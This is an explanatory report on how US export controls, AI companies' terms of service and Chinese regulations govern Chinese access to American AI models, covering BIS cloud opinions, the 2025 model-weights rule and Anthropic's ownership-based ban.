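# Chinese Access to American AI Models: Restrictions on Named Systems and the Absence of a General Ban

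## How access to an American AI model can be restricted

American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable publicly available AI models, known as frontier models, and sell access to them over the internet in most countries. Mainland China is the largest market that OpenAI and Anthropic exclude. Chinese programmers and companies still use American models, some through lawful purchases abroad and others through routes that the sellers forbid.

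No general US law forbids a Chinese company from using an American model online. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off foreign access to two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it withdrew the order 18 days later. Access usually depends on the seller's terms of service, which vary by company. OpenAI and Google have sold to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, while Anthropic refuses such customers.

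### Ways to get a model, and what crosses the border

The core of an AI model is a file of learned numbers called its weights. Whoever holds that file and has enough computing power can run the model, copy it or retrain it, and the developer cannot switch it off. American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their business partners run, and let customers use them remotely.

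The simplest way to use an American AI model is through an app such as ChatGPT, where a person types a question and reads the answer. A company that wants to build a model into its own product uses an API, a software interface that lets its programs send requests to the model and receive replies. It can also buy this service from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which runs the model in its own data centers and bills the customer directly.

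In all of these cases, the customer sends text to a server and gets the model's answer back without receiving the model's weights. This is called model access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, considered a similar arrangement for ordinary software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. It added that an export of technology might still occur, presumably because the returned data could contain controlled technical information.

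With coding assistants, some software does cross the border. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, installs a program on the user's computer, but the model that generates the code remains on the server.

Anyone in China who has a copy of a model's weights has the whole model, and no one can revoke that access. Some American developers publish the weights of certain models for anyone to download, in China or elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company asking about cloud computing that publicly available software is not subject to its regulations, and this principle would seem to cover published weights too. The dispute over Chinese access is about models whose weights the developer keeps private.

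### What Chinese companies want, and what Washington fears

Chinese users want American models mainly for programming. In June 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top six places in a coding index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes an account by Afra Wang, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology. She met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026, and none of them used a Chinese coding tool. The sample is small, and Wang herself warned of confirmation bias. In July 2026 Alibaba, which has its own coding tool, banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*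 (2026), so some of them were probably using it.

Chinese companies also sell apps and cloud services to customers abroad. A foreign subsidiary that can lawfully buy an American model can build it into those products, and may need to if its competitors do.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model imitates the stronger one mainly on the kinds of task in the collection, but this can save a great deal of research and doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Anthropic told the US Congress in June 2026 that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Alibaba did not comment on the accusation.

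The US government fears both distillation and hacking. In April 2026, the White House warned of large-scale Chinese efforts to reach advanced American systems through networks of intermediary accounts. The strongest models can also find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traced the June order to reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on those abilities. The order also cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models.

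Even a sale to a commercial company in Singapore can raise a military worry if the company is under Chinese control. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the usual argument that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. This argument is about what Beijing could demand, and it does not show that any particular subsidiary has handed anything over. How much weight to give it depends on how far one thinks a seller should act on the possibility alone.

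### US law, company terms and Chinese law

A Chinese technology group might have its headquarters in China, a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, and an engineer in California who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Rules from three sources determine whether each of them may use an American model.

US law applies mainly to the American seller. Export controls are the part most relevant to AI models, and the government can punish a company that exports without a required license. Treasury Department sanctions can separately bar services to particular countries or persons.

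Terms of service are a contract between the seller and the customer. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and warns that it may block or suspend an account that someone uses or offers to others elsewhere. A customer who breaks such terms may lose the account, and perhaps face a lawsuit, without breaking any export rule. The seller can also change its terms at any time, and more quickly than a government can change a regulation.

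Chinese law can also restrict access. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023, which the Library of Congress summarized in *China* (2023). They apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must apply for a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the regulators can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The Measures exempt the development and use of AI that does not serve the public. Inside Privacy noted in *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* that the Measures do not explicitly prohibit Chinese companies or consumers from using a foreign provider's service.

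So the headquarters does not violate the Measures merely because its programmers consult an American model. Other Chinese rules may still apply, especially those on sending data abroad. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned about relay platforms, which are resellers that pass requests from China to foreign models. Its concerns included unauthorized data transfers, and it advised developers to choose authorized platforms and protect their data.

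Anthropic's terms, US law and Chinese law can therefore treat the same act differently. If the Singapore subsidiary uses Claude for its own office work, it breaks Anthropic's terms, but no general US rule prohibits that use and the Chinese Measures do not apply.

### The terms of export law

BIS runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. These items are often called "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, but the regulations also cover purely commercial items, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out. Most items covered by the EAR leave the United States without a license. Whether an exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission to send a particular item, depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

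The regulations define several kinds of movement, and the Chinese group can illustrate each. Suppose an American firm holds a file of weights for which BIS requires a license.

- An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). Sending the file to the headquarters in China is an export, and so is sending it to Singapore.
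- A reexport, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) puts it, is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the Singapore subsidiary forwards the file to its parent, it makes a reexport, and American rules follow the file there.
- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The subsidiary makes one if it passes the file to another company in Singapore.
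- A deemed export takes place inside the United States. It is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The deemed export rule can apply to the engineer in California. "Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American research laboratory, explains that a conversation or a look at the plans can be enough to release it. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship finished programs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule also exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees, so it would stop applying to the engineer on the day she received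 a green card.

These definitions all assume that someone receives an item, or the technology or source code behind it. A subsidiary that sends a question to a model through an API receives an answer. The main legal difficulty in restricting online use is determining whether the subsidiary has also received something that the EAR controls.

Chinese regulators have proposed a similar distinction for their own industry. In October 2026 they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said the draft covers transferring a model or deploying it on servers overseas, but not foreign use through APIs, websites and apps.

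### What a restriction attaches to

Restrictions also differ in what triggers them. Some apply to a specific item, such as a chip above a certain performance level, a file of model weights or, as in June 2026, a named model. Such a rule suits concerns about hacking, because many different users could do harm with a model that writes working attacks. The rule can also affect customers who have no connection to China.

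OpenAI's list restricts access by location. It includes Singapore and the United States but not mainland China or Hong Kong, so it excludes the group's headquarters but does not by itself exclude the subsidiary or the engineer. A seller can check a customer's location fairly easily, but the customer can also easily disguise it. Google has acknowledged that geographical limits alone will not stop a sophisticated user from distilling its models.

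The US government can also restrict specific customers through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which nobody may send items covered by the EAR without a license. Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) that an interagency panel approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Even if these firms were listed, it would remain unclear whether they could use American models online, because a listing restricts sending items.

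Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates. The exclusion also applies to customers who use a cloud company to access the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore is therefore excluded along with its parent. It is less clear whether the rule covers the private subscription of an engineer who works for such a company in California, because the rule concerns companies and organizations.

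Finally, a rule can restrict particular uses of a model. Google's terms forbid distillation by anyone. US regulations require a license for any service that an American knows will directly help to make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this applies even to cloud services that the EAR do not otherwise cover. In principle, such rules best address the US government's concerns because they do not restrict ordinary customers, but they are also the hardest to apply. The weapons rule applies only if the seller knows, or is aware of a high probability, that its service will directly help to make such weapons. A seller can seldom tell from a request to correct a few lines of code what the finished program is for.

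## 2009 to 2025: why online use fell outside export law, and the attempt to control model weights

BIS worked out its position on online use years before anyone sold access to a large language model. Between 2009 and 2014, it answered three inquiries about whether cloud computing made a company an exporter, and its answers left most remote use of software outside the EAR. BIS kept that position in January 2025, when it issued a rule on AI models.

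### Three answers about cloud computing

The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official list of what BIS controls, covers commodities, software and technology, but not services. If an engineer in Virginia runs a calculation for a client in Shanghai and emails the answer, the computer and the program stay in Virginia, so neither is exported, however powerful it is. Only the answer goes abroad, and the engineer needs a license only if it contains controlled technology.

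The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this reasoning to the cloud in January 2009, when it answered five questions from a company about services that sell computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's machines, and the provider could not see which applications they ran. BIS replied that such a service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

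The results of a customer's computing do cross the border, so the company also asked whether the provider was the exporter of those results. BIS said it was not, because under the EAR the exporter is someone in the United States who both controls the sending of an item and gets the main benefit of the transaction. A foreign customer gets the benefit of the results but is not in the United States, so BIS did not treat the customer as the exporter either.

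The outcome is different when an American customer puts controlled data in the cloud. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) gives the example of an American company that uploads technical data, which someone in India then downloads. The law firm expected the government to hold the company responsible, not the cloud provider.

Another of the five questions was about an older rule that did restrict remote use. BIS let companies export certain computers without a license provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition was impractical for clouds where many machines share the work and nobody can tell which machine serves which user. The condition still applied where someone could identify the individual machine.

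That older rule helps to explain why export law covers chips more easily than models. A private model on an American server stays in the United States, but a chip in a foreign data center has crossed a border. BIS can make the chip's export depend on who will use it afterwards, as it did in November 2026 for the renting of advanced chips.

In January 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered whether American cloud providers needed deemed export licenses for foreign citizens they employed as network administrators, who might be able to see controlled technology that customers had stored. In the opinion, listed as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" in the agency's *Advisory Opinions*, BIS reasoned that a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export either, so it needs no license.

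Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) pointed out the flaw in this argument. The deemed export rule exists for people who are not exporters in the ordinary sense. Nixon Peabody noted the same oddity and warned that the opinion seemed to leave the customer responsible for what the provider's staff could see. The 2011 opinion concerns employees rather than customers, so it has little direct bearing on Chinese use of AI models, but it shows how far BIS was willing to extend the premise that a cloud provider exports nothing.

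The closest parallel to a private AI model is in the November 2014 opinion on cloud-based storefronts, where customers run an application on a server without downloading it. The inquirer also asked about encryption software that sellers could not freely send to certain foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that officials of those governments could use the software on an American server without a license, because no export took place. It gave the same answer for software that a private company abroad had lawfully received and offered from its own servers.

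DeButts (2014) thought this settled the question, and that sellers could now let foreigners use controlled software in the cloud without an export license. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses the program exactly as someone who has installed it at home does.

The strength of that objection depends on the purpose of export controls. Where the program runs hardly matters if the purpose is to keep a capability from a foreign government, but it matters a good deal if the purpose is to keep control of the program, because a remote user cannot copy the program, study its code or pass it on, and the seller can cut the user off. The definitions in the EAR suit the second purpose. Washington's fears about AI, however, are largely about what a remote user can do with a model, such as finding flaws in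 software or collecting answers for distillation.

None of the three opinions was about AI, and each depends on its facts. BIS told the 2009 inquirer that any deviation from the facts in its letter might change the result. The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) called the area a minefield, because a provider that sends the user any software or technology along with the service is again subject to the EAR.

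The services that BIS considered in 2009 processed customers' own data and returned the results, whereas a language model can give a customer information that was not in the question, such as how to make a part for a jet engine. If the answer contained unpublished technology that BIS controls, sending it could be an export, as BIS acknowledged in 2014. The AI company would also find it harder to argue that it was not the exporter, because its own model had produced the answer. Such cases are probably rare, since models learn largely from public text and published information is not subject to the EAR, but the opinions do not settle how the rules would apply to them.

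### Limits that applied all the same

These opinions did not allow American companies to serve every Chinese customer. The best-known restriction, the Entity List, often requires a license even for ordinary items, such as office computers, that suppliers could otherwise ship to China without one. This can badly damage a listed company that depends on American parts, but it has much less effect on one that wants an online service.

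If a listed company opens an account with an American AI provider, the license requirement normally does not apply to its questions and the model's answers, because on BIS's reasoning they involve no export of software. The provider would need a license to send the company a file of private weights. It might also need one to send a desktop program or unpublished manuals, or to have an engineer explain the system, because BIS said in 2009 that such help counts as technology if the information is not public. A cautious provider might refuse the customer rather than work out which parts of its service are lawful.

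For most of this period, the list also applied only to the companies it named and not automatically to their subsidiaries. BIS's Affiliates Rule changed that for a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, before BIS suspended the rule for a year, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

Under a separate rule, section 744.22 of the EAR, an exporter needs a license to send any item covered by the EAR if it knows that the item is for an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the Chinese armed forces, even one that is on no list. This rule, which BIS invoked against Anthropic in June 2026, also applies only when an item is exported. In practice, it is hard to find out who the customer really is. After BIS issued new guidance in May 2025, Kharon, a company that sells data for such checks, advised exporters to look for hidden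 Chinese ownership and to learn more about who China's military-intelligence users are. Kharon profits from this kind of advice, but a supplier that knows only a customer's trading name can't easily identify the customer without it.

Section 744.6 comes closest to covering online use directly, because it regulates what Americans do as well as what they send. It contains the weapons rule that BIS applied to cloud services in 2009. In response to an inquiry that year, BIS said that a provider who knew of a user's missile work should consider where the user was, but did not have to ask about nationality.

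In 2009 section 744.6 required direct assistance, but BIS has since rewritten it to cover "support", which includes any service that an American knows may assist or benefit a prohibited activity. Since 2021 the prohibited activities have included Chinese military intelligence. An American AI company that learned that one of its customers was a signals-intelligence unit of the Chinese army would therefore need a license to keep answering the unit's questions, even if no file left the company's servers.

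The rule is weak because it depends on what a company "knows". A company cannot escape it by deliberately looking away, but a provider with millions of accounts will know very little about most of them, and intelligence officers are unlikely to reveal their occupation when they sign up. The rule lets the government punish a company that knowingly served such a customer, but it does little to keep the customer out.

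Treasury sanctions are stricter because they can prohibit services themselves. When the Treasury blocks a person or company, Americans need permission to deal with it, whether or not an item crosses a border. BIS ended its 2009 opinion with a reminder that the inquirer might need a Treasury license for certain destinations or persons. According to Nixon Peabody, the Treasury still had no formal position on cloud computing in 2011. The firm expected the Treasury to object to cloud services for blocked persons or embargoed countries, regardless of BIS's view on exports. As late as 2013, BIS was the only main export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

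The United States has no general embargo on China, so Treasury sanctions apply to particular Chinese companies and people, and to companies in which blocked persons together own at least half. An ordinary software company in Hangzhou is not blocked, and neither is the Singapore subsidiary of a large Chinese technology group unless the Treasury has acted against the group or its owners. A blocked Chinese company may not lawfully buy an API subscription from an American seller, even if export law would allow the sale.

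### The control on model weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models.

BIS gave several reasons for choosing to control weights. A model is useless without them, even to someone who has its design and code. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in to stop a model from helping with weapons. Weights are easy to copy, so a single leak could spread worldwide and give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. Producing comparable weights independently would require thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was already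 restricting.

The control applied to closed-weight models, those whose developers have not published the weights, if their training had taken 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for ability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of models trained with less computing were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little.

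An exporter needed a license to send such weights to any country, including allies. BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse, if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent company outside the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those 19 places could usually receive weights without applying for a license if they met certain security conditions. They could also keep the weights in most other countries, but not in China.

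Because this test considered ownership, an American cloud company could have used the exception to store weights in its own Singapore data center, while a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary would have faced a presumption of denial. A wholly Singaporean company would have faced the same presumption because Singapore was not on the list.

The rule also covered deemed exports. It exempted regular employees of companies based in the listed places, so a Chinese engineer at an American AI company could keep working with its weights. The exemption did not cover an engineer in California working for a Chinese group.

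The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. BIS also warned American cloud companies that if a customer with a parent outside the listed places rented computing power to train a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer meant to export the resulting weights. If so, the cloud company should apply for a license or tell the customer that one was necessary. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that this warning effectively restricted renting computing power to Chinese AI developers, which the earlier chip rules had not covered. The text is milder than that because it did not forbid the service, but many providers would probably have turned such customers away.

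BIS exempted all open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none that had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Users could also retrain an open-weight model to a limited extent without making the result subject to the control.

Another exemption covered closed models that were no more capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a sufficiently capable open model. The exemption did not depend on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing such a model.

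BIS wrote that a strategy based on the physical location of weights and chips would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It made no exception for users in China. It presented this as an advantage, because foreign customers could benefit from American models while the weights stayed in safe places. In 2009 and 2014 BIS had interpreted old definitions for companies that asked, but in 2025 it chose deliberately to leave online use open, aware of the risks of advanced AI. The existing limits on weapons work, military intelligence and blocked persons stayed in force, but a commercial company in Shanghai could have used an American model above the threshold without breaking this rule, if the seller was willing to serve it.

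### How large a model had to be

The rule included a method for counting operations. In a simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data needs about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how each parameter should change. That makes 6N for each piece of data, and for a training set of D pieces:

total operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads during training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs

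6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the line. With 500 billion parameters and the same data, the result is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

and an exporter would have needed a license for the weights unless one of the exemptions applied.

The smaller model was only 4 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens, about 4 percent of the original amount, would have closed that gap, and the count included later training, such as the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The formula also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they can be much larger in total and still fall below the threshold.

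A technical note covered models trained on other models' output. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to its model's training total. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train that other model.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. But if a fifth of its training had used unpublished answers from the private 500-billion-parameter model above, the developer would have had to add that model's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the small model would have come under 4E091 like the larger one. BIS had in effect written a rule about distillation, but it applied to the resulting weights and not to the questions sent through an API.

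The note would have done little against a Chinese developer. A company that distilled an American model and then published its own weights, as several leading Chinese developers do, would have been exempt. A company that kept its weights private would have needed a license even to pass them to another company in China, but only if it had trained them on chips subject to the EAR, and BIS would have had great trouble finding out. The note mattered more for American companies because it would have stopped them from avoiding the control by distilling a large private model into a small one and exporting the small one.

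### The decision not to enforce the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to begin complying. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told BIS officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. It also objected that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon. American companies and allied governments had protested as well. These complaints were mainly about the burden on industry and the ranking of friendly countries, which arose chiefly from the limits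 on chips. They were not an argument for letting China have American weights. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips, the diversion of American chips and the use of chips to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

At the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's announced rescission of the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12, GAO found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which therefore remained legally in effect. GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was merely telling the public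 how it would use its discretion.

For a year and a half, American regulations required a license to export the most advanced private weights, but BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies had to judge the risk for themselves. BIS formally removed 4E091, along with most of the rest of the rule, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

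Without 4E091, private weights have no entry of their own on the control list. The Entity List and the military-intelligence rule still apply to them, because weights are a file that a company can send. But an American developer might well need no license to sell its weights to an ordinary commercial company in China, though the leading developers have shown no wish to do so.

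## 2024 and 2025: the companies' own rules on selling to China

Because export law did not restrict most online use, American AI companies decided for themselves which Chinese customers to serve. They began with lists of countries. In 2025 Anthropic added a rule based on who owns the customer, which OpenAI and Google do not seem to have copied.

### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI publishes no list of excluded places, but it treats any country or territory missing from its list of supported ones as unsupported. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, points out that OpenAI left mainland China and Hong Kong off the list from the day it released ChatGPT. In February 2023, Chinese regulators told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites.

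Anthropic took the same approach. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* gave an early list of 95 countries where people could use the company's Claude 2 chatbot. The list left out both China and Canada, so a country's absence did not necessarily mean that Anthropic distrusted it. Anthropic has since added Canada, but the list in its *Where can I access Claude?* still omits China.

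These lists concern where customers are, but OpenAI also considers how they pay. It warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from outside the listed countries. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose its account for paying with a mainland Chinese card, even though its ownership alone would not disqualify it.

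### OpenAI's block and Microsoft's exception

For more than a year, OpenAI enforced its list unevenly. It blocked the ChatGPT website for visitors with Chinese internet addresses, but Lu writes that developers in China could often still use the API without disguising their location. The connection sometimes failed, and it was unclear why OpenAI had not blocked this access too.

On June 24, 2024, OpenAI emailed users that it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting July 9, according to *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024). OpenAI supported 188 countries and regions at the time, and the block affected mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the step as enforcement of an existing policy.

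OpenAI did not explain its timing, but Lu suggested it might have been preparing for regulation. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and in May Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed models. She also thought OpenAI might be worried about hacking and about Chinese developers training their models on its outputs. The regulatory explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because BIS chose not to restrict online use in its rule on model weights six months later, but OpenAI could not have known that in June.

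Chinese AI companies saw a chance to win customers. Zhipu AI offered 150 million free tokens to developers who switched, and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time. Lu doubted that many developers thought the Chinese models were good enough, since they had put up with resellers and unreliable connections in order to use OpenAI's.

The block did not apply to the same models when Microsoft sold them. On June 25, Microsoft published a guide on its official account on the Chinese app WeChat to moving work from OpenAI's API to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud version of the service. Businesses applied with their company's details or a work email address. Three Azure China customers told The Information that they still had access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*.

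Some reports gave the impression that OpenAI's models were running on Azure China, a separate cloud that Microsoft runs with a local company, 21Vianet. But in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that nothing had changed and that eligible customers in China used models deployed outside the country. Microsoft was in the best position to know. If its account is right, its Chinese customers had ordinary remote access to the models, and no weights had to enter China.

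The technology writer Kevin Xu, whom Lu quotes, attributed the difference between the two companies to their incentives. Microsoft sets an ambitious sales quota for each region, while OpenAI had none and could leave a market more easily. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also received 20 percent of the revenue Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models, so it may have kept profiting from customers in a country it had just blocked.

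A developer's list of supported countries has little effect if a cloud company can sell the same model under different rules. Anthropic's terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud already allowed them to use it only in the countries and regions that Anthropic itself supported (Anthropic, 2024).

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Rules based only on a customer's location still allowed access by a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred organizations anywhere in the world "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products, such as China. It said this includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

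Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who focuses on the AI industry, as saying that no major American AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. BIS had already considered ownership in January 2025, when it judged foreign recipients of model weights partly by where their ultimate parent company was located, but it had not applied that test to online use.

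Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the state. It worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that eventually served Chinese military and intelligence agencies. It also said that they could distill its models to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. This concern is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

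Anthropic put the revenue lost to the rule at the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. If that is accurate, Chinese-owned companies had been buying a great deal of access to Claude despite the country list.

One objection is that ownership is a crude measure of risk. The rule excludes a games studio in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner, even if nobody suspects the studio of anything. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that it lets Chinese-owned companies use its products where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. Monitoring can catch a customer who is already distilling a model, but it is less useful against the danger Anthropic stressed, because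 a subsidiary's past requests do not show what Beijing may demand of it later.

The rule may also achieve little if other American companies serve the customers Anthropic turns away, as Microsoft did within a day of OpenAI's announcement in 2024. This objection is strong if the aim is to keep American AI in general from Chinese companies, but weaker if the aim is to protect Claude from distillation, which Anthropic can pursue on its own.

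Exclusion could also strengthen Chinese AI companies by sending them customers. Lu recalls that Baidu's share of the Chinese search market rose from less than 60 percent in early 2009 to more than 70 percent in mid-2010, after Google left. The pattern has been less clear with AI models, since the developers Afra Wang met in January 2026 were still not using Chinese coding tools, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both tightened their rules by then.

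### Working out the 50 percent

The ownership test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary but harder to apply to a chain of companies that each have several owners. Suppose a group headquartered in Hangzhou owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software company in Malaysia. Local investors own the rest of both.

The holding company is over the limit. For the software company, one method is to multiply the shares along the chain:

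0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

By this method, the group indirectly owns 36 percent of the software company, which is below the limit. The other method is to check for a majority owner at each step. The group owns a majority of the holding company, so it counts as owning the holding company's entire 60 percent stake, and the software company is excluded. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method.

Multiplying does not always favor the customer. Suppose instead that the Hangzhou group owns 45 percent of the holding company, which still owns 60 percent of the software company, and that the group also owns 30 percent of the software company directly. Multiplying and then adding the direct stake gives

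(0.45 × 0.60) + 0.30 = 0.57,

or 57 percent, which is over the limit. On the step-by-step method, the holding company's stake does not count because the group has no majority in it. Only the direct 30 percent remains, and the software company passes.

Anthropic's wording is also unclear about whether to add together the stakes of unrelated owners. If two Chinese companies each own 30 percent of a firm in Singapore, the plural "companies" suggests that their stakes count together as 60 percent, but the wording is not explicit. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned falls outside the restriction, which applies only above 50 percent, whereas the Treasury's sanctions test applies from exactly 50 percent.

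Anthropic's ban covers organizations controlled from unsupported places, which it said "includes" majority-owned ones. A customer without majority ownership from such a place may therefore still be excluded. For example, a Chinese group that holds 40 percent of a company's shares and can appoint most of its directors might well control it.

### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on October 8 and said that most of the changes, which took effect on November 12, were meant to clarify existing rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the regional policy now excludes any business that is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, and any business that is controlled or majority-owned by individuals or organizations in such a region. The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies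 as owners. Under the new wording, control alone is explicitly enough to exclude a business, so the policy probably excludes the Malaysian software company in the first example, however its ownership share is calculated.

Some Russian media reported the policy as a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November page with the May 12 version and found no difference, so Anthropic had probably adopted the broader wording by the spring.

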